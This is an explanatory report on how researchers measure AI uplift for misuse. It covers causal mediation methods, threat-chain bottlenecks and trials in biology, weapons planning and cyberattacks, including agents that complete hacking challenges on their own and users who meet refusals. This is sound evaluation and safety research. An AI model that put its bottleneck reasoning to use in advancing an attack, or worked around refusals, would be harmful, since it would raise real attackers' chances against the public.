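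4. access → knowledge → starting → finishing

We could measure the fourth pathway alone only if people had the knowledge they gained from AI when they decided whether to start, but not when they did the work. Nobody can be in both states, and no trial records how much the same person would know with AI and without it.

Causal theorists call a variable like knowledge in this example a recanting witness, because the calculation requires it to take contradictory values on different pathways. Pearl left open which path-specific effects researchers can recover, but he later answered this with Chen Avin and Ilya Shpitser, as *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) explains. They showed that when there are no hidden variables, researchers can recover the effect along a chosen set of pathways if and only if that effect has no recanting witness.

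According to *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026), researchers can still estimate the effects along the first two of the four pathways under standard assumptions. They can also estimate the combined effect of the third and fourth, but separating those two requires stronger assumptions. A developer could use the combined estimate to learn how much harm comes from what people learn.

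### Causes that leave no correlation

Opposing pathways can also mislead researchers who infer causes from correlations without an experiment. Many of their methods assume faithfulness, which Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, sums up as "no causation without correlation". In the starting-and-finishing example, access and finishing are uncorrelated, so a researcher using such a method would conclude that access does not cause finishing. This would be wrong if access helps people through one pathway and hinders them through another.

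*A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) expresses the same problem in equations, using a version of the contraceptive pill case in which the two pathways cancel. With X for the pill, Z for pregnancy and Y for thrombosis,

Z = αX and Y = βZ − γX, so Y = (αβ − γ)X.

If γ = αβ, the pill's effects on thrombosis cancel out, so the two are uncorrelated. Researchers can't detect the cancellation from these three variables alone, because the same pattern of correlations would appear if the pill and thrombosis were unrelated and both influenced pregnancy. We can reject that explanation only because we know something about the order of events. When a pathway contains more steps, researchers can sometimes detect the cancellation from the data.

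A study can miss a difference when opposing effects nearly cancel. The usual defence of faithfulness, that exact cancellation would be an extraordinary coincidence, doesn't address this problem. If 21% of starters with AI finished, instead of 20%, access would raise the overall share from 12% to 12.6%. A trial would need about 47,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. Some methods therefore assume strong faithfulness, which requires the correlations to exceed a minimum size. *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (2012) finds that this assumption can be quite restrictive even with three variables.

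Kennaway objects that some systems reliably produce cancellation. A thermostat turns up the heating when the weather gets colder, so the room stays at the same temperature. In his simulation of a simple controller, the correlation between the controller's output and the variable it controlled was 0.002, even though the output directly affected the variable. More data would not solve this problem. Cybersecurity could behave similarly if companies hired more defenders whenever attacks increased. The number of break-ins might then stay steady while AI made attacks more frequent and defence more expensive.

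A randomised trial doesn't need faithfulness to estimate an average effect, although an average of zero still doesn't rule out opposing pathways.

### Experiments on separate steps

Researchers can replace many of these assumptions with further randomisation. They could give some people AI only while they decide whether to start, some only while they do the work, some in both phases and some in neither. If AI makes people more likely to start but worse at the work, the four groups' results should match the four cells of the table. If the completion rate fell only because less skilled people started, about 12% of each group would finish instead.

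In this design, people may remember what they learned from AI in the first phase, and those who know they will lose access may decide not to start. The design also needs many participants. At 80% power and a 5% significance level, researchers would need about 550 people per group to distinguish 18% from 12%, and about 880 to distinguish 8% from 12%. A chain of five steps would need 32 groups to cover every combination of access and no access. Varying access at one important step and giving everyone the same tools at the others requires fewer participants, but the result then applies only with those tools.

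Researchers can also randomise the mediator itself. In Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto's parallel design, some participants join an ordinary trial, while others join one in which researchers randomly assign both access and the mediator. For example, researchers could tell some people to start the task. This works only if people told to start do as well as they would have done by choice, but unwilling participants may not try as hard. Researchers could instead offer randomly chosen people a bonus for starting, although the result would apply only to people whom the bonus persuades.

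If each person takes part in both kinds of trial, researchers also have to assume no carryover. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) notes that leaving weeks between sessions makes this assumption more plausible but often costs more. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) still describes designing experiments that can reveal mediation as a methodological challenge.

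A more practical design for misuse studies is to score each step of a threat chain, the sequence of steps that must all succeed for a plan to cause harm. To measure AI's effect on the second step, researchers can give everyone a correct result from the first and have them all attempt the second. Comparing only the people who passed the first step could mislead, because AI may have changed who passed. But giving everyone a correct result, like using separate tasks in the biology trial, doesn't show whether people's own work at one step would have been good enough for the next.

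Researchers can also compare a group that uses a model with safeguards to a group that uses it without them. If the safeguards block help at only one step, the difference in the groups' final results measures how much that help contributes when other assistance remains available. But people who receive a refusal might abandon the whole task. The comparison would then still measure the overall effect of the safeguards, but not the effect of help at that step alone.

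### Why the bottleneck matters most

The probability of completing a threat chain is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ,

where each p is the probability of success at a step, given success at all earlier steps. The table uses an invented chain of four steps.

| AI assistance | Success at each step | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90%, 80%, 5%, 50% | 1.8% |
| Adds 10 points at the first step | 100%, 80%, 5%, 50% | 2.0% |
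| Adds 10 points at the third step | 90%, 80%, 15%, 50% | 5.4% |
| Makes every step except the third certain | 100%, 100%, 5%, 100% | 5.0% |

The third step is the bottleneck. An extra 10 points there raises the chain's success more than perfect assistance at the other three steps combined. If people already succeed at a step with probability p, helping with that step can multiply the chain's success by at most 1/p, which is about 1.1 at the first step and 20 at the third. A benchmark that averaged the four steps' scores would rise by 2.5 points in both the second and third rows. If AI made the third step certain, the chain's success would rise to 36% and the fourth step would become the bottleneck.

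Multiplying the success rates of steps tested separately can give a badly wrong estimate of how many people complete the whole chain. Five steps with a 61% success rate each give a product of 8.4%, but if the same people succeed at every step, the actual completion rate is 61%.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports a discrepancy of almost exactly this size. Its estimates for the phases of one kind of cyberattack, taken from a 2025 study, multiply to 0.084. Results from a simulated network put the success rate of the whole attack at 0.60 for a model at the level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The paper leaves the sevenfold difference as an open question and uses the higher figure to estimate harm. Dependence between steps and improvements in AI since the earlier estimates could each explain some of the difference. A test of the whole chain is probably better evidence of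 whether a model can complete the attack. However, it is less useful for deciding which step to defend, and a simulated network may be easier to attack than a real one.

### Google DeepMind's framework for cyberattacks

The most detailed attempt to find bottlenecks in cyberattacks is *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, by Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025). The researchers drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from over 20 countries, and on other records of past incidents. They selected seven typical attack chains, including phishing and denial of service, and divided each into phases from gathering information to achieving the attacker's goal. They then looked for the phases where AI could save attackers the most effort.

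To check their list of bottlenecks, Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten of Google's security experts to estimate the days of work and other expenses needed to repeat each phase of 13 major attacks without AI. They converted the days into dollars and counted a phase as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of an attack's total cost. Preparing the attack tools was a bottleneck in nine attacks and averaged 36% of the cost. Gathering information was a bottleneck in seven and averaged 19%.

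This definition concerns cost instead of the probability of success, and the costs of the phases are added together, not multiplied as probabilities are. If AI eliminated the cost of a phase that accounts for 36% of the total, the whole attack would still cost 64% as much as before. The estimates are also rough, because they come from one company's experts and a few unusual attacks. A single attack raised the average cost of the final phase from $16,500 to $525,000.

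Rodriguez and colleagues then gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 unpublished hacking challenges that tested skills needed at the bottlenecks. It solved 11, including 4 of the 28 medium challenges and 1 of the 12 hard ones. Its success rate was 40% on avoiding detection and related skills, 30% on developing malicious software, 11% on gathering information and 6% on exploiting flaws. The researchers concluded that AI at the time mainly helped attackers work faster and at a larger scale, without giving them breakthrough capabilities.

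The model did best at skills that matter mostly in two later phases, which together averaged less than 10% of the estimated cost. Help with these phases would therefore make little difference to the cost of an attack. But the experts were pricing attacks that had already happened, so their estimates don't account for similar attacks that failed because defenders noticed them. If detection usually stops attacks, help with avoiding it could matter much more than these phases' share of the cost suggests.

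The challenges also tested the model by itself, so they did not measure uplift. The 12,000 attempts show where attackers sought help, which is useful for choosing what to test, but they do not show whether AI made the attacks more successful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that researchers can rarely use such records to attribute a trend to AI with confidence. The conclusion about breakthrough capabilities is out of date because it rests on an early-2025 model that could run only 30 commands per challenge.

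Later researchers have used the idea of bottlenecks, but the works discussed here do not repeat Google DeepMind's measurements with newer models. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses bottleneck analysis as related work but does not explicitly analyse bottlenecks. It proposes judging each request partly by how far an answer would advance an attack and how much skill that part of the attack requires. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still lists bottleneck analysis among its suggested projects, and also proposes a standard dataset of past cyber operations that would record the capabilities attackers used, the defences they faced and the outcomes. If the dataset included failed operations, researchers could use it to estimate how often attacks fail at each phase, as well as what resources each phase requires.

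## Whom have AI systems helped in biology and weapons-planning studies, and at which steps?

Google DeepMind tested its model alone, but several biology studies have measured what people can do with AI. The largest of these in a laboratory is the eight-week trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Active Site, a research nonprofit, randomly assigned 153 novices to two groups. The 77 people in the AI group could use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, while the other 76 could use only the internet. Most participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. They worked alone for up to 156 hours. They received safety training and a stated goal for each task, but no instructions.

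The main outcome was whether a participant succeeded at all three core tasks, which together model the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The tasks were cell culture (keeping human cells alive over several generations), molecular cloning (joining pieces of DNA) and virus production (making a virus that can't replicate by itself). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for these and two other tasks.

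| Task | AI group | Internet group |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only nine people completed the core tasks, four with AI and five without. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), which is compatible with anything from a cut of about three-quarters to more than a doubling. If one more person had succeeded with AI and one fewer without it, the AI group would have had the higher success rate.

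By the bounds on individual effects, the share of these novices who succeeded only because of AI is between 0 and 5.2%, since it can't exceed the success rate with AI. Anywhere from none to all of the four people who succeeded with AI may have needed it. This range takes the observed rates as exact. Allowing for sampling error, the true success rate with AI could be as high as about 13%, and so could the share who succeeded only because of it.

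The internet group completed the whole sequence more often than the AI group, but multiplying the three core success rates in the table gives the opposite order, with 2.0% for the AI group and 1.2% for the internet group. The actual completion rates are much higher than these products, partly because participants could attempt virus production only after succeeding at cell culture, so the virus production rates already include success at cell culture.

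### Progress without completion

AI may have helped most with getting started and moving through the early steps. The researchers divided the tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the control group at 21 of them, all but the last step of molecular cloning. (Active Site's own summary counts 16 of 17 steps.) This is weaker evidence than it would be if the steps were independent. A participant who reaches the sixth step has also completed the first five, so a few capable people in one group can put it ahead at many steps.

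A statistical model of progress through the steps allows for this. It gave a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. The clearest gain was in cell culture, where the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. More of the AI group eventually succeeded (69% against 55%), but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the difference was significant (80% against 62.5%, p = 0.025), but excluding people with poor attendance may have left the groups mismatched.

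Because so few people finished the harder tasks, the researchers also partially pooled the results from all five tasks after the trial. They estimated that AI would multiply success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect is positive. For the core sequence, they estimated 1.32. These are probably the best figures from the trial, and they suggest a modest benefit. But the pooling may hide a smaller effect on molecular cloning, which depended on the models getting long DNA sequences right.

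The trial gives almost no information about which novices gained. The researchers tested for subgroup differences only in cell culture, because too few people succeeded at the later tasks. They found no clear sign that AI's effect depended on nonverbal reasoning (p = 0.90), prior biology experience (p = 0.27), prior use of language models (p = 0.12) or YouTube searches (p = 0.38). But a comparison of two equal halves of the participants would have had 80% power only if AI's effects on them differed by more than 40 percentage points, about three times the average effect on cell culture. The test of biology experience also compared novices only with slightly more experienced novices, so it doesn't show whether trained biologists would gain more.

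### Wrong advice or unskilled hands?

The result surprised many specialists. Experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to complete the core tasks. One explanation for the low success rates is that participants lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing and can't easily put into words. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells or good technique look like.

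Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026) that this explanation is incomplete. They work with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and did the analysis with RAND. They read the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for the cloning task. Before doing anything by hand, participants had to select the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method, which they could do entirely on a computer.

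The original trial had recorded 56 of the 77 people as requesting the correct materials. Since only 12 of them finished, it looked as though most had failed at the bench. But many had requested several pieces of DNA, right and wrong, and then used the wrong ones. The notebooks give this count for the AI group:

| Stage of the cloning task | People remaining |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the AI group | 77 |
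| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 65 people who failed, 17 never requested materials, 31 chose the wrong pieces or method, and 17 made the right choices but still didn't finish. Counting only people who made the right choices raises the success rate at the hands-on stage from 21% (12 of 56) to 41% (12 of 29). If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and succeeded at that rate, about a third of the AI group would have completed the task, twice as many as did. This estimate is probably too high, because people who made the right choices may also have had better laboratory skills.

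The reanalysis also reports that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. This is a good reason to expect more uplift in a new trial, though how much more is unknown, and not to treat the 2025 result as evidence about current models. Better advice would remove one obstacle, but 17 people failed without facing that obstacle, and most of those who attempted virus production would still have had a hard task ahead.

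A smaller laboratory study is even less conclusive. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory a three-day task. On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished, compared with one of the five without it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in AI's favour about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck. After a second attempt, four people with AI had finished. The paper reports that three without AI had finished, but its own counts give two.

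### Larger gains on a screen

Studies of written and computer-based tasks have found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues gave novices difficult questions from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Scale AI, where several of the researchers work, reported that the gaps were largest on the longer and more complex tasks.

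Four of the benchmarks also had scores from experts who could use the internet but not language models. Novices with AI did better than these experts on three of the four. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. The result also doesn't show that novices with AI would outperform experts with AI.

The sample was small and uneven. The ten people without a technical background answered most of the written questions, and the other 47 did the programming tasks, usually one each. Some participants already had experience testing language models or writing prompts. A few found benchmark questions and their answers online. These limitations would not easily explain a fourfold difference, but they make the exact ratio uncertain, especially for people unlike these participants.

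Participants in both studies could use some of the same models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so better models can't explain why the effect was so much larger on computer-based tasks than in the laboratory. The main reason is probably that the models could do most of the computer-based tasks themselves. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often scored higher than novices who used them, so a novice could do well by submitting the model's answer. Novices in the laboratory couldn't hand their task over to a model.

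Benchmark questions also differ from the questions novices ask. Specialists write benchmark questions in technical language and include the facts needed to answer them, whereas a novice whose cells are dying has to notice that something is wrong, decide which details matter and describe them to the model. Active Site's researchers suggest that novices may also fail to recognise a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, notes that existing benchmarks, which use images and charts selected for scientific papers, may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work.

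Part of the gap comes from expressing effects as ratios. Since 55% of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, AI couldn't have multiplied that rate by more than about 1.8. But only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded at the core sequence, so AI could have multiplied that rate by up to about 15.

Poor use of the models is a harder explanation to assess. The models scored better alone than Zhang and colleagues' participants did with them, which suggests that the participants used them badly. In the laboratory trial, however, people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, did no better at cell culture. These comparisons weren't randomised, and people who were struggling may have asked for more help. Still, they suggest that simply encouraging novices to use AI more would not have closed the gap.

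### Amazon's study of weapons plans

Researchers can't ask participants to carry out an attack, so in weapons studies they usually ask for written plans. The largest such study is *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, in which Amazon tested a model before its release. Participants planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks in fictional scenarios. Except in the nuclear domain, they had to have taken at least one relevant university-level course. No participant could have a degree in the subject.

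The study had three groups. The first planned without AI on the first day and then returned to revise the same plan with AI. The second planned once without AI, and the third planned once with AI. The study estimated AI's effect on creating a plan by comparing people who started with AI to everyone who started without it. It estimated AI's effect on revising a plan by comparing the first group's revised plans with their original ones.

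Technical specialists rated each plan's accuracy and completeness, while specialists in terrorism and crime judged whether the attackers could carry it out undetected. Each plan had four to six raters, who didn't know whether its author had used AI. Amazon counted an improvement as "material uplift" only if it was statistically significant, was at least 10% of the rating scale's range, and appeared on the same measure in both the creating and revising comparisons.

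| Domain | Participants | Material uplift | Expert-level instruction from the model | Rated chance of success (study's threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 137 | no | 69% | 11% (55%) |
| Biological | 139 | no | 19% | 7% (26%) |
| Radiological | 120 | yes | 68% | 23% (7%) |
| Nuclear | 135 | no | 26% | 8% (17%) |

Only the radiological domain met the rule. The fourth column shows why good answers from a model aren't enough to establish uplift. Raters judged the model's instruction to be expert-level in 69% of chemical cases, almost the same share as in radiological ones, but the chemical plans did not improve enough to meet the rule. People may have been able to find equally useful information without the model, or may have failed to use its advice to improve their plans.

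The last column doesn't measure uplift either, because it includes only plans made with AI. The researchers based the thresholds on how often recorded plots had led to an attack or, in the nuclear case, a successful theft. The radiological threshold comes from just three of 42 plots. An expert's estimate that a plan has a 23% chance of success also differs in kind from the proportion of past plots that succeeded.

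The lack of material uplift in biology contrasts with the results of Anthropic's 2025 trials, which Zhang and colleagues say tested novices on acquiring biological weapons. According to the figures Amazon's researchers cite, access to Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores by 2.53, and access to Claude Sonnet 4 multiplied them by 1.70. But each condition had only eight to ten people, and Amazon and Anthropic tested different models.

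#### Opposite effects on creating and revising

In at least one domain, the model had statistically significant effects on both creating and revising plans, but in opposite directions, so an average over the two uses could have been close to zero. This is also a problem for Amazon's rule, which requires improvement in both uses. The requirement protects against false alarms but can miss dangers specific to one use. If a model greatly improved plans that people created from scratch but made existing plans worse, it would not count as providing material uplift, even though an attacker who wanted a plan would need only the first kind of help.

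The two estimates are not equally reliable. Nobody revised a plan without AI, so an improvement on the second day could be due to the model or to four more hours of work. Extra time is less likely to explain a decline, though people could have been tired or replaced good material while trying to use the new tool. A fourth group that revised its plans with only the internet would have separated these explanations.

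The ratings also depended on the raters' backgrounds. Technical specialists gave radiological plans created with AI a 28% chance of delivering the weapon, and plans revised with AI a 17% chance. Specialists in terrorism and crime gave them 21% and 28%. Neither difference is an effect of AI, because different people wrote the two kinds of plan and both groups used the model, but the differences suggest that technical quality and practical feasibility don't always improve together.

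All these results are ratings of plans that nobody carried out. Raters had to judge each stage as if the earlier stages had succeeded, and could credit missing detail if they thought the author would have added it with more time. The scores therefore depend partly on what raters imagined. Nobody knows how well such scores predict real success, and the laboratory trial gives some reason for caution, because participants there obtained written instructions much more easily than results.

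The paper's totals are also slightly inconsistent. It reports 527 participants, but the groups add up to 531. It reports 67 experts, but the two panels it lists have 46 and 32 members, or 78 in all. The expert totals may differ because the radiological and nuclear panels, which had 11 technical experts each, largely overlapped. Counting 11 people once instead of twice gives 67. Neither discrepancy is large enough to change the findings.

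Amazon then updated its content filters and trained the model to resist the kinds of request that had produced uplift. When Amazon repeated the tests, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. The radiological result therefore applies to the model before these changes.

### Should studies test novices or experts?

Amazon deliberately left out people with substantial expertise, for two reasons. The better one is that most developers' safety policies focus on whether a model newly enables people who could not otherwise pose a threat, and a study of novices tests this. Amazon's researchers also argue that experts can already plan such attacks, so including them would inflate the measured effect. This is mistaken for a randomised comparison, because expertise would be equally common in both groups, apart from chance. If experts did well without AI, including them would make the average effect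 smaller.

Critics of this focus on novices argue that experts will be able to use a dangerous capability first, because they know what to ask, can recognise bad advice, and may lack only one or two skills. By the time a trial shows that complete beginners can succeed, people with some training could have benefited for years. A hypothetical attack with four steps shows how much more an expert could gain than a novice. The expert has a 90% chance of succeeding at three of the steps and a 5% chance at the fourth, while the novice has a 5% chance at each. AI raises the chance of success at the fourth step to 50% for both.

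| Attacker | Success without AI | Success with AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 3.6% | 36% | 33 percentage points |
| Novice | 0.0006% | 0.006% | 0.006 percentage points |

AI makes both the novice and the expert ten times as likely to succeed, but only the expert becomes a serious threat. A trial of novices would almost certainly find no successes, with or without AI. This is a strong reason not to treat a null result among novices as evidence that a model is safe for everyone.

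The usual reply is that novices far outnumber experts. If one person in a million would attempt such an attack, a country of 300 million people would have 300 potential attackers, but its 200,000 biology PhDs would include only 0.2 on average. AI would have to raise an expert's chance of success by 1,500 times as many percentage points as a novice's for the two groups to add equally to the expected number of successful attacks. In the invented example the ratio is almost 6,000, so experts add more expected attacks. If AI instead raised a novice's chance by one percentage point and the gain for experts stayed the same, novices would add far more.

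The reply also assumes that experts are no more likely than anyone else to attempt an attack. Past attacks give some reason to doubt this. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate training in science, and the FBI attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a biodefence researcher. Two cases can't establish a rate, but they make it unwise to assume that the number of dangerous experts is negligible.

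The argument that experts will become capable before novices is also less certain if AI systems do more of the work. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the user's contribution often lowered the score. If a model could plan the work, direct automated equipment and correct its own mistakes, novices and experts might become capable at nearly the same time. Expertise should remain an advantage longest in work that people still have to do by hand.

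#### What trials of experts have found

Developers have tested experts mostly on written tasks. OpenAI's 2024 study *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* tested 50 experts and 50 students, half of each with access to GPT-4. Accuracy on a ten-point scale was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among experts and 0.25 points higher among students. Neither gain was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The larger gain among experts fits the view that they get more from AI, but the difference between the two gains was even less certain than the gains themselves, with about 25 people in each of the four groups.

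Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's safety tests, reports a later trial that found a larger effect. Biologists with PhD-level training who had access to AI scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, a significant difference. Even the best plans were not fully viable.

Better models probably account for some of the rise from GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, but the two trials differed in their tasks, scoring and participants, so their results can't be compared directly. The Mythos Preview result undermines the assumption that experts have little to gain. Both laboratory trials described above recruited novices, so they can't show whether experts' gains on written tasks carry over to practical work.

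There is some indirect evidence that professionals also get less help from AI in the laboratory than at a computer. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that scientists use AI widely but get less help from it in the laboratory. This doesn't rule out large gains for a few experts, because the average researcher's work may differ a great deal from that of somebody trying to overcome one particular obstacle.

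#### Lessons from the laboratory trial

In a post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, one of the Active Site trial's authors draws on its lessons to argue that researchers should begin piloting trials of how much AI helps experts now, because such trials will be much harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, there is no established way to score original research, and dangerous subjects require closer supervision. A crossover design would reduce the number of experts needed.

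The author sees some value in novice trials. The Active Site result led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. The trial also measured what novices can do without AI, which specialists had disagreed about. That baseline will make future results easier to interpret, such as a finding that AI adds 15 percentage points. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for one leading biology benchmark. The author thinks the shortage of people who can organise such studies is a bigger obstacle than money.

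Large trials can also be too slow to run before each release. Four new leading models came out during this one, and developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The post proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker benchmark tests used for each release are still a good guide. This would work only where a developer can tighten safeguards after release. The post also warns that other developers may later build tools around a model that make it more useful than it was in the trial.

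Forecasters seem to think that novice uplift raises risk, but less than proportionally. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. If only novices' part of the risk rose fivefold, that part would be about a quarter of the original total. Novices' share could be larger if the forecasters also doubted that success in a supervised laboratory would carry over to an attack.

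## Does the same AI capability help harmful users more than beneficial ones?

The biology and weapons-planning trials measured only misuse, so they can't show whether a model helps attackers more than it helps the people who would stop them. Researchers have studied both sides in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders look for the same flaws, and in persuasion, where people can use the same model to argue for or against a falsehood.

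A fair comparison requires measuring what harmful users and beneficial users each achieve with and without AI. Most of the experiments measure only one or two of these four results.

### Attackers with chatbots

RAND ran a trial for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which half of the 157 participants had access to leading chatbots of 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half had no AI. Participants had eight hours for capture-the-flag challenges, which involve breaking into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The challenges formed three chains, each making up a complete attack.

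AI access had little measurable effect on whether people completed a chain. Most estimates of uplift were not statistically significant at any skill level, and nearly everyone failed the harder chains with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among participants with a technical background.

RAND suggests that AI may be levelling skills, as some studies of other kinds of work have found, but calls the evidence limited. If the participants were split evenly between two skill levels, each of the four groups had about 39 people. The 13-point difference in AI's effect between novices and technical participants would then have a standard error of roughly 13 to 16 points, so it would not be statistically significant in an interaction test. Technical participants may also have had less room to improve because the task was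 easy.

Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, without making them better at every later step. Such help adds few completed attacks if a later step still stops most people, but it could lead more people to try.

Among those who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. Neither result was statistically significant, and AI may have affected which participants finished.

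Half of the people with AI encountered refusals, and 40% of that half, or about one in five AI users, had to follow up three or more times. Attackers who bypassed the safeguards might therefore have gained more.

A contest run by Hack The Box, a company that sells cybersecurity training, suggests instead that AI agents help skilled users more than less skilled ones. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the company compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that used no AI. Elite teams with agents completed up to 4.1 times as many tasks as elite teams without them, while less skilled teams did worse with agents.

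Teams chose whether to use agents, so the weak teams that did so may have been weaker to begin with. Task difficulty could also explain why the two results differ, since novices have the most room to gain on easy tasks, while only skilled people may be able to use the help on hard ones. Neither study is strong enough to show which attackers a chatbot helps most.

### Attackers with agents

Within months, it mattered less who benefits from a chatbot. Sperisen and colleagues at RAND gave the trial's challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models run commands on a computer and act on the results. Using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, it solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers put no real knowledge of hacking into their prompts and intervened only when a process got stuck.

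This overturned the conclusion that people without expertise could not complete the harder chains. Before, a novice needed malicious code that someone more skilled had prepared, even to exploit a known flaw. The distinction between onboarding and execution also became much less useful, because the agent does both. If every user gets the agent's result, uplift equals the agent's success rate minus the user's own, so the least skilled users gain the most.

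The follow-up is good evidence of uplift, even though it had no participants or control group. This is because its operator contributes as little as exploit_agent's did, and people without AI nearly always failed the harder chains in the first trial. The follow-up does not overturn that trial's estimate of how much 2025 chatbots helped people. It also leaves untested whether real novices would install the software, choose a target and deal with a stuck process.

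A null result for assisted people did not carry over to agents because the models were better and people no longer had to pass information between the model and the computer. Both changed at once, so the follow-up can't separate their effects. Suppose an attack has ten steps and the model's advice is always right, but a novice carries out each step correctly only 80% of the time. The novice would complete the attack 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), while an agent that gets each step right 98% of the time would complete it 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰).

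A live 24-hour cybersecurity contest at an American university provides evidence for both reasons. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) gave 41 students an AI assistant and recorded 2,299 chat messages. They also ran 12 combinations of agent software and model on the contest's 17 new challenges. The best combination earned 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place overall, at a cost of $96.

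Tang and colleagues concluded that participants' prompts often limited the results more than the model's reasoning did. Novices left out technical details or repeated the same question, hoping for a better answer. But removing the human was not enough, since all the agent programs did similarly badly with weaker models. The comparison between agents and students slightly favors the agents because it takes the best of 12 attempts, and because the students could choose among many models, some of them probably worse than the agents'.

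Other tests also show agents improving quickly, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as TechInformed summarised it, still held that AI systems could not reliably carry out long attacks without people. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated networks, one of which takes 32 steps to take over. Progress rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing power spent on each attempt, with no sign of levelling off. An attacker who lacks skill can therefore get further by paying for more computing power.

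In a separate AISI test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a whole simulated attack in three of ten attempts, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. With so few attempts, the true rate could be between about 7% and 65%.

Rapid improvement in AI models limits what any trial of attackers can show. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November 2025 estimate of 8 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, the length would more than triple in the eight months between the trial's August 2025 chatbots and the April 2026 agents. RAND published the trial in May and its follow-up in June.

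### Defenders repairing software

There is much less evidence from people on the defensive side. In *Helpful or Harmful?*, the patching study with hidden tests, the researchers plan to recruit 60 freelance developers but have so far reported only a pilot with eight PhD students. Each student had 20 minutes per program to repair two flawed programs by hand and two with GPT-4o mini, a small model that was already old.

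| Result of the pilot | By hand (16 repairs) | With AI (16 repairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Average time, in minutes | 15.6 | 13.8 |
| Ran out of time | 5 | 7 |
| Passed the visible functional tests | 9 | 8 |
| Genuinely secure repair | 7 | 8 |
| Passed the functional tests but still insecure | 2 | 0 |

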